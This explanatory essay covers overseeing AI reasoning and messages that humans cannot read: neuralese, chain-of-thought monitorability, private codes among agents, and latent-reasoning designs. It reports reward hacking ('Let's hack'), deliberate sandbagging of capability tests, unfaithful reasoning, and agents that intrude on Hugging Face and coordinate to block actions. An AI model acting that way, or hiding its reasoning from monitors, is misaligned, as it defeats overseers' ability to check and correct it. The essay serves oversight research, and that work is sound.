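# Overseeing AI Communication That Humans Cannot Read

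## What makes AI communication unreadable, and what an overseer needs from it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, take in and produce text. A model working through a hard problem usually writes its intermediate steps in ordinary language, and models that work together usually send each other written messages. People who supervise these systems depend on that text to look for mistakes, misuse and signs that a model is pursuing something it should not. They read it themselves or have other AI programs read it.

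A model computes internally with long lists of numbers, and engineers have found ways to let it reason directly in those numbers or pass them to another model instead of using text. Agents can also develop their own codes using ordinary words. In all of these cases, a human can no longer follow what is going on by reading, so supervision has to rely on something else.

### One sentence on its way through a model

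Suppose a user types "The train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at". Software first splits this text into tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often 100,000 or more, and stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one.

The vectors then pass through the model's layers in sequence. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from earlier positions. After some of these layers, the vector for "it" may already encode that "it" is the train. The vector that a layer computes for one token is called an activation, or hidden state. To avoid repeating all this work for each new word, the model also stores a pair of vectors (a "key" and a "value") for every earlier token at every layer. Attention reads from this store, which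 is called the KV cache.

The top layer produces a final hidden state for the last word, "at". The model converts that state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token, say "16". That token becomes the next input to the bottom layer, and the process repeats.

Only the token returns to the model's bottom layer for another round of processing. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the model's other intermediate results remain in the KV cache, but each stays at the layer where the model computed it. Later tokens can use a result from layer 20 only in the layers above 20. The output of the top layer does not enter the cache at all.

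This is why it helps a model to write out its working. If a calculation takes more successive steps than one pass through its layers allows, the model can write an intermediate result, such as "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes", and continue from it as if a person had supplied it. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

### The text bottleneck

A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits of information, so a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits. If the hidden state behind that choice consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, its raw capacity is 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* for a vector of 2,560 numbers and get a ratio of about 2,700.

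Some of the information lost when the software picks a word is useful to the model. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess-playing models, gives the example of a hidden state that represents several plausible next steps, or doubt about which is right. Once the software has picked a word, that doubt is missing from the input to the next step. But reducing the hidden state to a word helps a supervisor, because it forces long reasoning through something a person can read.

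The 65,536 bits are only an upper bound, because they count every pattern the memory could hold, and a model may be unable to tell most of those patterns apart. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) therefore puts the capacity of a vector at d × log₂ B, where d is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information and B is the number of values the model can distinguish in each. A model that could use only 20 coordinates, and could only tell high from low in each, would get 20 bits from a vector, barely more than from a token.

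*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tried to find how much of a vector's raw capacity a real model can use. The researchers froze Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors are 4,096 numbers wide, and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it. This worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens. They estimated that the model gained about 4,900 bits of information from the vector, or about 7 percent of the vector's raw capacity.

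Even that figure is probably too high. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, repeated the exercise but required perfect reproduction, which they achieved for about 1,440 tokens on average. When they put such a vector before an ordinary task, the model did worse on multiple-choice questions, even with the original text still available to it, and almost lost its ability to write free-form answers. The vector had made the model recite a text without giving it information it could use for anything else.

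Evidence from a working system supports this. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a block of text and revises it over many passes, sending vectors from each pass to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) reduced each vector to its eight most probable tokens and saw no loss on benchmarks. They warn that the model's design pulls these vectors towards the vectors for real words, so vectors in other designs may contain more information that humans cannot read.

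Text also carries less information than it could. In tests of agents' memory, *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) reports that recording one component of a situation in plain English took about 20 tokens. A compact code needed about half as many, but the model reading it made more errors. So English is redundant, and some of the redundancy helps the reader. The thousandfold ratios describe what the medium permits, and none of these experiments shows a model coming close to that. Still, a vector needs only a few dozen usable bits to carry more information than a token, which is reason enough for engineers to want to remove the bottleneck.

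### Three channels and the word "neuralese"

There are three main ways in which AI systems can reason or communicate without readable text.

A private code uses ordinary symbols or words with meanings that only the communicating agents share. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a simulated town where AI agents called a claim a "clean null" when a sound test of it had found nothing. One agent then turned the phrase into a result code in a grading tool. Anyone can read the words, but understanding a result requires knowing what the tool counts as a proper test.

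Latent reasoning takes place within one model. The system feeds the hidden state vector back in as the next input instead of converting it into a token, so that step of reasoning never becomes text. In a latent message, one model or agent sends another its activations or cache entries instead of writing a sentence.

These leave a supervisor with different problems. With a private code, the supervisor has a complete log of words but no reliable dictionary. With latent reasoning or latent messages, there may be no log unless someone saves the vectors, and then someone has to work out what they contain. A design can also mix text with latent reasoning. The model that Wang and colleagues built still picks a token at every step, but it feeds the hidden state back alongside the token, so it produces normal-looking text while a second, unwritten channel runs in parallel.

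Communication in vectors is usually called "neuralese", a term whose meaning has shifted. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed it for the vectors that artificial agents learn to send each other during training. In one of the paper's games, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. An observer looking at the numbers could not tell whether the cars were reporting their exact coordinates or only announcing when they entered and left. The paper proposed translating such messages by finding human phrases that would lead a listener to the same beliefs as the original message.

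*AI 2027*, a speculative scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shifted the meaning of "neuralese" to a process inside a single model, in which the model's vectors are passed back to its own early layers, "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information" (quoted in *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*). The essay *What is neuralese?*, written in 2026 after press reports about OpenAI's Astra model, also uses the word only for this internal loop. By December 2026, when Microsoft issued a public warning about neuralese, general usage had broadened. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, applied the word to both reasoning and messages between agents. Microsoft's own definition, as Baronchelli reports it, covers any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or unintelligible to them.

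That last definition is so broad that it could cover a secret message in plain English. The term "neuralese" is more useful if it refers only to reasoning or communication carried in a network's own vectors instead of human language. It then covers latent reasoning and latent messages but not private codes, which need different remedies.

### What an overseer needs to know

Scalable oversight means methods that let people, usually with help from AI, supervise AI systems that outnumber or outperform them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the aim as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. They expect any solution to involve getting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models.

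In their own experiment, a modest start, participants answered difficult questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. Together they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than the participants did unaided. All the help came through ordinary conversation, in which a person can question the model, ask again and compare the answers. A person can't do this with a vector unless something first turns it into words.

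A related term, monitorability, means how well an overseer can tell relevant facts about a system's behaviour from what they can observe of it. The relevant facts depend on the case. When one agent messages another, an overseer may want to know what the message says, whether it affects the receiver, and what the sender is trying to do.

An overseer can learn what a message means, whether it affected the receiver, or why it was sent without learning the other two. Suppose one agent tells another that the train arrives at 16:15. If the second agent ignores the message and checks the timetable, a perfect translation describes something that made no difference. If the overseer deletes the message and the second agent changes its plans, the overseer learns that the message mattered but not what it meant. Neither the translation nor the deletion would show whether the first agent wanted to be helpful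 or wanted its colleague out of the way until 16:15. Andreas and colleagues had already noticed part of this problem, pointing out that a translation that gets the listener to act correctly can still leave the listener believing something false.

A model's motive often matters most for safety. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a test for dangerous abilities. The wrong answers are harmless in themselves, but the model's reason for giving them is worrying, and an overseer cannot learn that reason from the answers alone.

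### Readable reasoning as a safety tool

Chains of thought seemed to offer a way to learn a model's motives. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, made the case for this. Much of the argument rests on how developers train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Training typically rewards the correct final answer rather than the reasoning, so there is little direct pressure on the reasoning to look respectable. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. A second AI program can read the chain of thought and flag such lines.

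Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why overseers might be able to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. On hard enough tasks, the model has to write its reasoning down, because the results of a long series of steps can return to its first layers only through the tokens it writes. On easier tasks, it may tend to write its reasoning down even though it doesn't have to, which is a weaker basis for oversight because the tendency can change. Even where writing is necessary, the architecture guarantees only that some of the reasoning passes through tokens. Whether people can understand those tokens depends on the habits the model picks up from human text.

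The authors called the opportunity fragile because ordinary engineering decisions could end it:

- Heavier training on final answers alone could let the reasoning drift away from legible English.
- Training the chain of thought directly, for instance to be shorter or to contain nothing offensive, could make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions.
- Training only the final answers to look good could have a similar effect, because largely the same network produces both.
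- New architectures that reason in vectors might not need to write anything down.

They recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when choosing an architecture. They also said reading chains of thought should supplement other safety research, not replace it.

That caution was justified, because a readable chain of thought can be unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises the early evidence. Turpin and co-authors added hints towards a wrong answer to their prompts, and the hints could sway the models' answers without being mentioned in the written reasoning. Lanham and co-authors replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler; if the answer stayed the same, the model had not needed the reasoning.

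An overseer needs more than faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage. Reasoning in a language the user cannot read scores poorly on legibility but may still contain every step. Translation can repair poor legibility but cannot supply missing content. For this reason, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats missing information as the most acute problem, ahead of illegible text and monitors that misjudge what they read.

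A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer even on hard questions, where the model has not settled on an answer before it starts writing. Bürger and colleagues tested this with difficult medical diagnoses that the model got right less than 1 percent of the time without a chain of thought, so the reasoning could not be a justification for an answer it had already chosen. They compared how often the model reached the diagnosis with and without a particular detail about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24 percent. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

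Their explanation is that a model may need text for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, while another factor influences the answer in a single pass through the layers. They expect monitoring to become reliable for behaviour that takes many consecutive steps devoted to it, so it would work better for elaborate scheming than for a quick bias. This hypothesis depends on developers not training the chain of thought to look good, the model having little control over what it writes there, and the text staying legible.

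## Private codes that arise when agents are trained or work together

An overseer who reads agents' messages assumes that the agents use words roughly as people do. This assumption is fairly safe for a model that has only been trained on human text. It becomes less safe when developers reward agents for succeeding at a task together, or let them work together for a long time, because a private code can serve the agents as well as English does.

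### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case, the signalling game, in 1969. A sender sees an object and sends a symbol to a receiver, who cannot see the object. The receiver then acts. If the act fits the object, both players get a reward; otherwise, neither does.

Suppose the object is equally likely to be a cat, a dog or a fish, and the sender can say "cat", "dog" or "fish". The receiver has to point to the right animal. At first both choose at random. If the sender says "fish" when it sees a cat, and the receiver happens to point to the cat, both earn the reward, and training makes each more likely to repeat its choice.

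To succeed every time, the sender needs a different word for each animal and the receiver has to reverse the sender's choices. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign three words to three animals:

| Code | Word for a cat | Word for a dog | Word for a fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "cat" | "dog" | "fish" |
| 2 | "cat" | "fish" | "dog" |
| 3 | "dog" | "cat" | "fish" |
| 4 | "dog" | "fish" | "cat" |
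| 5 | "fish" | "cat" | "dog" |
| 6 | "fish" | "dog" | "cat" |

All six codes earn the full reward in every round, so players have no incentive to choose code 1, which is English. A code that uses one word for two animals earns less, because the players can be right at most two-thirds of the time. With eight objects and eight words there are 40,320 perfect codes, so players who start without a code will almost never arrive at the human one by chance.

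### Early experiments with trained networks

In the 2010s researchers began training neural networks to play such games. Lazaridou and co-authors set the pattern in 2017 with referential games, in which the receiver must pick the sender's target out of several candidates. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Signals to Structure* that networks trained this way developed codes that worked but often lacked compositional structure. In a compositional code, each part of a message stands for part of the meaning, as "red" and "square" do in "red square".

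Several papers of the time nevertheless reported that agents had invented language people could interpret. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) examined when that happens. One agent saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values, which made 64 possible objects. The other agent did not see the object but knew which two attributes it had to report, such as colour and shape. The agents exchanged symbols for two rounds, and then the second agent guessed the values of those attributes. The researchers trained the agents on 80 percent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

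In the first experiment, each agent had 64 symbols. The answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols. This worked perfectly in training, but the agents got only 25.6 percent of new cases right, because they had no agreed code for objects they had not seen.

The researchers then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, matching the three attributes and their twelve values. The meaning of the second answer depended on the first, and the same symbol stood for different things in different tasks, so the values did not have fixed names. Success on new cases rose to 38.5 percent.

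Only a harsher restriction produced a compositional code. The researchers allowed four answer symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds, so that it could no longer tell the first round from the second. The questioning agent then came to use Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour, and the answer 1 to a question about colour always meant blue. Success on new cases reached 74.4 percent. The new cases were a fifth of 64 objects, or about 13, so the exact percentages matter less than their order.

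A compositional code is much easier for an outsider to decode. Fifteen dictionary entries, three for questions and twelve for answers, are enough to follow a conversation about any of the 64 objects. But the code is no closer to human language, since Y could just as well have meant colour. Agents built on language models have large vocabularies and usually some memory, the same conditions under which the networks developed their least readable codes.

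The best-known example of drift comes from Facebook's 2017 study of negotiating chatbots. Baronchelli recounts that the bots began to diverge from human language when both learned from each other, so the researchers kept one bot fixed as a model trained on human dialogue. The animal game shows why this helps. If the receiver always interprets words as English, a sender using code 1 is always right and a sender using code 4 is never right. Popular accounts exaggerated the episode, saying that the company shut down two bots in alarm because they had invented a secret language.

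### Does the message matter?

Agents can also exchange symbols that have no effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) therefore separates two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that the sender's message depends statistically on what it has observed or what it is about to do. Positive listening means that a message changes the receiver's behaviour. Formally, at least one message must lead to a different expected course of action by the receiver than an empty message would.

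To test for signalling in the animal game, an observer compares the log of animals with the log of words. If the sender says "dog" whenever it sees a cat, its word depends on the animal. To test for listening, the observer swaps or blanks the word and watches where the receiver points. If the sender uses code 4 consistently but the receiver always points to the cat, the sender is signalling but the receiver isn't listening, and the pair is right a third of the time.

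In their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) warn that in practice a receiver may ignore even informative messages. In a simple referential game, a low score reveals this problem, because the agents cannot do well without communicating. In a richer environment, agents can often succeed without communicating, so a high score is little evidence that the receiver uses the messages. Lazaridou and Baroni therefore recommend measuring the causal effect of messages on the receiver's actions.

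Both tests are easy to pass. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand", since a single message that changes behaviour is enough. A sender using code 4 and a receiver using code 1 pass both tests but get every animal wrong. The tests also cannot distinguish one successful code from another, so all six give the same results. They do help an overseer identify which messages deserve attention. Because the tests don't require reading the messages, researchers can run similar causal tests on messages made of vectors.

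### Shorthand among language models

A language model has already learned English from an enormous amount of human text, so it starts out using English with other agents. It drifts into a private code only when something gives it a reason to, such as a reward for brevity or a channel that does not allow ordinary words.

Talebirad and colleagues used the second approach to see whether language models can invent a code. Two copies of GPT-5.4 mini played 200 rounds with eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. The sender could use only short strings from a small alphabet, and the receiver chose among four candidates. The researchers did not train the models, which had to work out a code from the record of earlier rounds. The most reliable pairs kept private notebooks and had 25 possible messages. They chose correctly about 87 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected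 from guessing.

In runs with notebooks and 27 possible messages, at least one position in the string came to stand for a single feature, but which position stood for which feature varied from run to run. A dictionary compiled from one pair of agents would therefore mislead someone reading another pair's messages. When agents had only a window of recent rounds, three-quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object. The receiver resolved the ambiguity by looking at the four candidates, so an overseer would need to see them too.

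The instructions required these agents to develop conventions and forbade natural language, so the experiment is evidence that agents can invent a code, not that they are inclined to. The agents also made no attempt to hide the code. In one example, the sender wrote in a logged explanation that "A B A" meant a small red circle. An overseer with access to such explanations can use them to decode the messages, as long as the explanations are accurate.

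Agents can drift into private codes without such instructions. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) presents GlossoGen, a platform for controlled experiments led by Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby. In one scenario, a stranger finds a sick alien and has to describe its symptoms to a distant doctor, who replies with instructions. The patient deteriorates while they talk. According to *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the project, an instruction in one experiment began as a full English sentence and shrank over several rounds to "@D8fB", which the other agent still acted on correctly.

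New languages appeared only when agents were under pressure to be brief, could discuss their strategy between rounds, and ran on the most capable models. That suggests precautions such as not penalizing agents for every word. But weaker models that could not have invented a code learned one by seeing it used, so using only weaker models offers little protection once a code is in use. A monitoring model that reads the same messages might also learn the code, though it could learn to act on the code without being able to explain it to a person.

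### How many tokens a private language saves

Companies pay for AI by the token, so some researchers develop compact languages on purpose. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) showed a language model worked examples and asked it to design a symbolic language that would use fewer tokens without making the reasoning worse. They tested each of the hundreds of resulting languages on new problems, then asked the model to improve the ones that had produced short, correct answers. After five generations, a model chose one or more of the surviving languages for each new question.

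According to the abstract, the method cuts generated tokens by a factor of three to six while maintaining accuracy, but in the detailed results the factor ranges from about 1.6 to 5 across four models and seven benchmarks. With Qwen3-32B on graduate-level science questions, the average answer fell from 983 tokens to 209 and accuracy barely changed. On competition mathematics, which was harder to compress, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 8,190 tokens to 2,979, and its accuracy fell from 86.2 to 82.5 percent.

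These counts cover only the tokens the model generates. The model also has to read a description of the language, 500 to 2,000 tokens long, though a system can store that text and reuse it across questions.

Pei and colleagues explain the saving with a lower bound on the expected number of tokens, which is the information needed to reach the answer divided by the most information one token can supply. If an answer needs 100 bits and each token supplies at most 2, the model has to write at least 50 tokens. If each token can supply 10 bits, the minimum falls to 10 tokens. Pressure to write fewer tokens therefore pushes the model to pack more meaning into each one, and human readers depend on much of the redundancy this removes.

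The further a developer compresses a language, the less readable it becomes. *EcoLANG* (2025) took a milder approach for simulations of social behaviour. It filtered out synonyms and selected rules for building more concise sentences, which cut token use by over 20 percent without making the simulations less accurate. The lay summary of *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes its languages as made "without caring about human readability", but each comes with a written description of its symbols and rules that an auditor can start from.

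Pei and colleagues acknowledge that compact reasoning could make it harder for humans to audit a model and notice misconduct. They suggest having a smaller model write a readable explanation at the end. But that explanation would be a separate text, and it could be unfaithful to the reasoning, just as an ordinary chain of thought can.

### Reasoning that drifts during training

A model working through a long problem writes notes that it will read later, so it is in effect both sender and receiver. Because reinforcement learning, or training by reward, usually scores only the result, the model can end up writing notes that only it can use.

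Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5's reasoning text is somewhat denser, more jargon-filled and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. According to a passage from the card quoted in Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, Anthropic used AI tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts and found illegible reasoning in a few training environments, during long attempts at a task. The model began to use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, and usually returned to a more normal style just before it used a tool or answered a person.

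The sample that Belshaw reproduces appears to come from a solitaire card game. It is dense with card symbols, arrows, skulls and hyphenated abbreviations, and includes the German "verdammt" and a long scream in capitals. Among the decipherable parts, "7♣→8♥" presumably means moving the seven of clubs onto the eight of hearts, and "cell" a space for holding a spare card. Belshaw is inclined to call this compression rather than a language, which seems right for this sample. Anthropic found little sign of deceptive actions in the transcripts. The difficulty for an overseer is that the planning happens in the part that is hard to read, before the readable text at the end.

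### Ordinary words with local meanings

Strings like "@D8fB" at least warn a reader that something is missing. Familiar words give no such warning.

In September 2026 the AI company Emergence described an experiment in which agents built on eight models lived together in simulated towns for 16 days. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reported that up to half of the messages in some of these towns were indecipherable. That title and Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) both suggest secrecy, but agents can be hard to follow without trying to hide anything. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) disputes most of the conclusions people drew, and gives the example of "The ledger remembers", a phrase that agents used more than 5,000 times. It served as a warning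 that the town kept a record of what everyone did and that others would check it. A newcomer can work that out from context, so the share of messages that baffle a reader at first sight probably overstates how many cannot be understood.

Baronchelli and co-authors measured local meaning more directly. Groups of ten agents played a guessing game about six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on the model Qwen labelled the objects with words such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63 percent of the time in the final 20 rounds. Agents from different groups did so 16 percent of the time, even after the researchers matched objects across groups to maximize agreement.

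So "red" had a meaning in each group, but that meaning largely differed between groups. Agreement within a group was also far from complete, so even a perfect record of the group's habits would sometimes mislead an overseer about what a particular agent meant.

The same team tracked newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Most names stayed local, but about half of those that spread widely in Moltbook's first fortnight turned up again in April or later. In the simulated towns, some names also became tools that other agents could call by name. Agents built 50 such tools, and 29 were each used by at least eight of the ten agents in a town.

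Agents also coined names during a real intrusion. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, around 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. One agent made up the name RESETWATCH in a message, and another then gave it to a tool for recording resets of their environment. Others used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions on shared infrastructure. Baronchelli concludes that overseers have to read such names alongside what the agents do. This is sound advice, but following it takes far more work than searching a log for suspicious words.

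### A penalty for leaving human language

Developers who train agents can add a cost for unusual language. Instead of maximising the expected reward E[R] alone, training maximises

E[R] − β·KL(policy‖human-language model).

The policy is the agent's current way of choosing words. The human-language model is a fixed copy trained on human text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over the messages the agent sends, where p is the probability the agent gives a message and q is the probability the human-language model gives it. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and grows when the agent favours messages to which the human-language model gives low probability. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

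In the animal game, suppose the human-language model is shown the animal and gives the right English word a probability of 0.98 and each wrong word 0.01. A sender that always uses code 1 has a divergence of ln(1/0.98), or about 0.02, while one that always uses code 4 has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. With β at 0.1, code 1 scores 0.998 and code 4 scores 0.54, so the codes no longer tie and the sender scores higher by using English.

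The penalty discourages drift without forbidding it. If code 4 also brought an extra reward of 0.3, say because its messages were shorter, it would score 0.84 and still lose. With the same extra reward and β halved, it would score 1.07 and win. A large β is safer, but it also discourages useful behaviour to which the human-language model assigns low probability.

A deeper problem is that the penalty may preserve the words but not their meanings. Suppose the human-language model sees the conversation but not the animal, and gives each of the three words a probability of one-third. Every code then has the same divergence, ln 3 or about 1.1, so all six are tied again. The problem can go further, as in Baronchelli's guessing game, where the objects have no features and there is therefore no correct English word to which a reference model could give a higher probability.

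Limiting the vocabulary has the same weakness. *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025) describes a signalling game in which the speaker must describe an image in natural language, and both agents receive a reward of 1 if the listener picks the right image. This limit excludes "@D8fB", but it does not exclude code 4 unless something else ties the words to their usual meanings.

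The penalty also works only during training. The agents that Talebirad and colleagues studied formed their codes without any change to their weights, by reading the record of earlier rounds. Even a model that stays close to human text can do this, because people also pick up abbreviations they see in a conversation. Developers can write a rule against private shorthand into a model's instructions or training, but someone still has to check whether the agents follow it.

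### Rewording the message

One way to check for a private code is to have a separate model reword each message, keeping its ordinary meaning, before the receiver gets it. If the agents do as well as before, the information they needed was probably in the ordinary meaning. If they do worse, some of it may have been in the exact wording.

Suppose two agents use the word "red" for an object that has no colour, and they choose the right object out of three 95 percent of the time. When a paraphraser changes "red" to "crimson", their success rate falls to 33 percent, the same as guessing. The agents had given "red" a private meaning that "crimson" did not share. Deleting the message could have caused the same fall, but paraphrasing keeps the ordinary meaning, so it tests whether that meaning was enough for the agents to succeed.

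Performance can also fall when the messages contain no private code. A paraphraser that turns "arrives at 16:15" into "arrives in the afternoon" removes information the receiver needed, and it can just as easily damage file names and program code. Testers therefore need to know how much performance falls when the same paraphraser rewords messages that people wrote for the same kind of task. The method fails on messages such as "@D8fB", which a paraphraser cannot reword without knowing the code.

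Agents that perform well after their messages are paraphrased may still be using a private code. If the paraphraser replaces "red" with "crimson" and the receiver treats the two words as equivalent, the private meaning survives. Agents could also signal by which facts they mention, or in what order, and a careful paraphraser would preserve both. If developers paraphrased messages throughout training, the reward would favour codes that survive paraphrasing.

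## Reasoning that a model carries forward as vectors

Latent reasoning leaves no words to study, unlike private codes. Meta's Coconut replaces some of a model's written steps with vectors. A looped transformer departs less from written reasoning, running some of its layers several times before it produces each token. Looped transformers caused alarm in September 2026, when a news report said that OpenAI had used the design in a model called Astra.

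### Coconut: a vector in place of a word

Researchers at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in December 2024. The model feeds its top-layer hidden state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. It can do this for several passes and then go back to writing words.

A model might be asked when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. An ordinary model might write "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes", then "14:40 plus 1 hour is 15:40", and finally "16:15". Coconut could make a few passes that produce only vectors and then write "16:15". If the answer came out as 16:05, a reader could look for the faulty addition in the ordinary model's written steps, but with Coconut they would have only the question and the wrong answer, unless someone could decode the vectors.

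The design is attractive because written reasoning uses many passes to produce words like "so" and "the", which contribute little to the answer. A vector can also represent several possible next steps at once. In Meta's experiments, Coconut did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles that required searching many paths, but worse on school mathematics.

The way developers train such a model makes its vectors hard to read. Training relies on backpropagation, which starts from an error in the output and works out how each earlier number should change to reduce it. In an ordinary reasoning model, choosing a token interrupts this calculation, because a token can't be adjusted slightly and there is nothing between "15" and "16". In Coconut the calculation continues through the fed-back vectors, so training can change each of their numbers in whatever direction helps the next pass, and nothing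 keeps the result close to a human concept. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) identify this kind of training as an especially likely way for intermediate steps to become hard to monitor.

Coconut also has a practical drawback in training, because it has to finish computing each vector before it can start on the next. An ordinary model training on a written solution can process all the words at once, since they already exist.

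### Looped transformers: the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, still produces a token at the end of every pass, but it runs some of its layers several times within the pass. If a 60-layer model runs its middle 20 layers four times, the vectors go through layers 1 to 20, then through layers 21 to 40 four times, and then through layers 41 to 60. That makes 20 + 80 + 20 = 120 layers of computation, although the model stores the weights of only 60. The developer gets more performance from a smaller model, and some designs can vary the number of loops so that a hard token gets more computation than an easy one.

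A looped model can still write out its reasoning, but it does more of that reasoning in each pass. It might convert 95 minutes to hours and minutes and add them to 14:40 before it produces its first token, so it has less need to write "1 hour 35 minutes".

A model that loops through its layers differs from an ordinary model only in degree. As Sheffield and colleagues point out, a 60-layer model that runs all its layers twice does about as much unwritten computing as a 120-layer model that runs them once, and nobody would call what the 120-layer model does a new kind of reasoning. The problem is that a developer can use far more than two loops.

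One variant removes even the limit that each token sets by letting the loops share one KV cache. The 2025 paper that proposed recurrent depth for language models also proposed this variant. With a shared cache, the first loop for a new token could read what the fourth loop computed for the previous token, so a late result would return to an earlier stage without passing through text. In the 60-layer example, each further token could lengthen the hidden chain by about three loops, or 60 layers. A log of the output would look the same with or without the shared cache.

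### Measuring how far a model can go without writing

Korbak and colleagues argued that long reasoning in a standard transformer has to pass through its written text. How far that argument applies to a given design depends on how much reasoning the design allows between one readable point and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computing steps that a system can take without passing through something readable.

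Depth can be measured by counting the layers a model runs before it produces a readable token. The ordinary 60-layer model has a depth of 60, because it produces a token after every pass. Running the middle 20 layers four times per pass raises the depth to 120. If the model feeds back ten vectors before producing a word, as in Coconut, the depth is 660, because it makes ten 60-layer passes for the vectors and one more for the word. Longer written reasoning doesn't increase the depth, since the count restarts at each token.

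A layer is a poor unit for measuring serial computation because designers disagree about what counts as one, and some layers do more than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. They break the calculation into simple operations, most of which take two numbers and return one, and count the operations along the longest path. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps, because adding them in pairs leaves four numbers, then two, then one. In general, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, and most of a model's work consists of very large sums.

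A model's official depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, excluding extremely large circuits. Without the size limit, any model would count as shallow, because a giant table could list its output for every possible input. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit in practice, so published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's figure.

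Sheffield and colleagues give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the hidden state, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With vectors 4,096 numbers wide and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps. The example then comes out as follows:

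| Design | Layers between written tokens | Approximate circuit depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 60 | 4,920 |
| Middle 20 layers run four times | 120 | 9,840 |
| Ten vectors fed back, then a token | 660 | 54,120 |

No open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this count. The looped model is well within that range, but feeding back ten vectors takes a model of modest size to more than three times the maximum, and feeding back a thousand would take it to almost 5 million. The two teams allow slightly different elementary operations, so figures from the two papers can't be compared directly.

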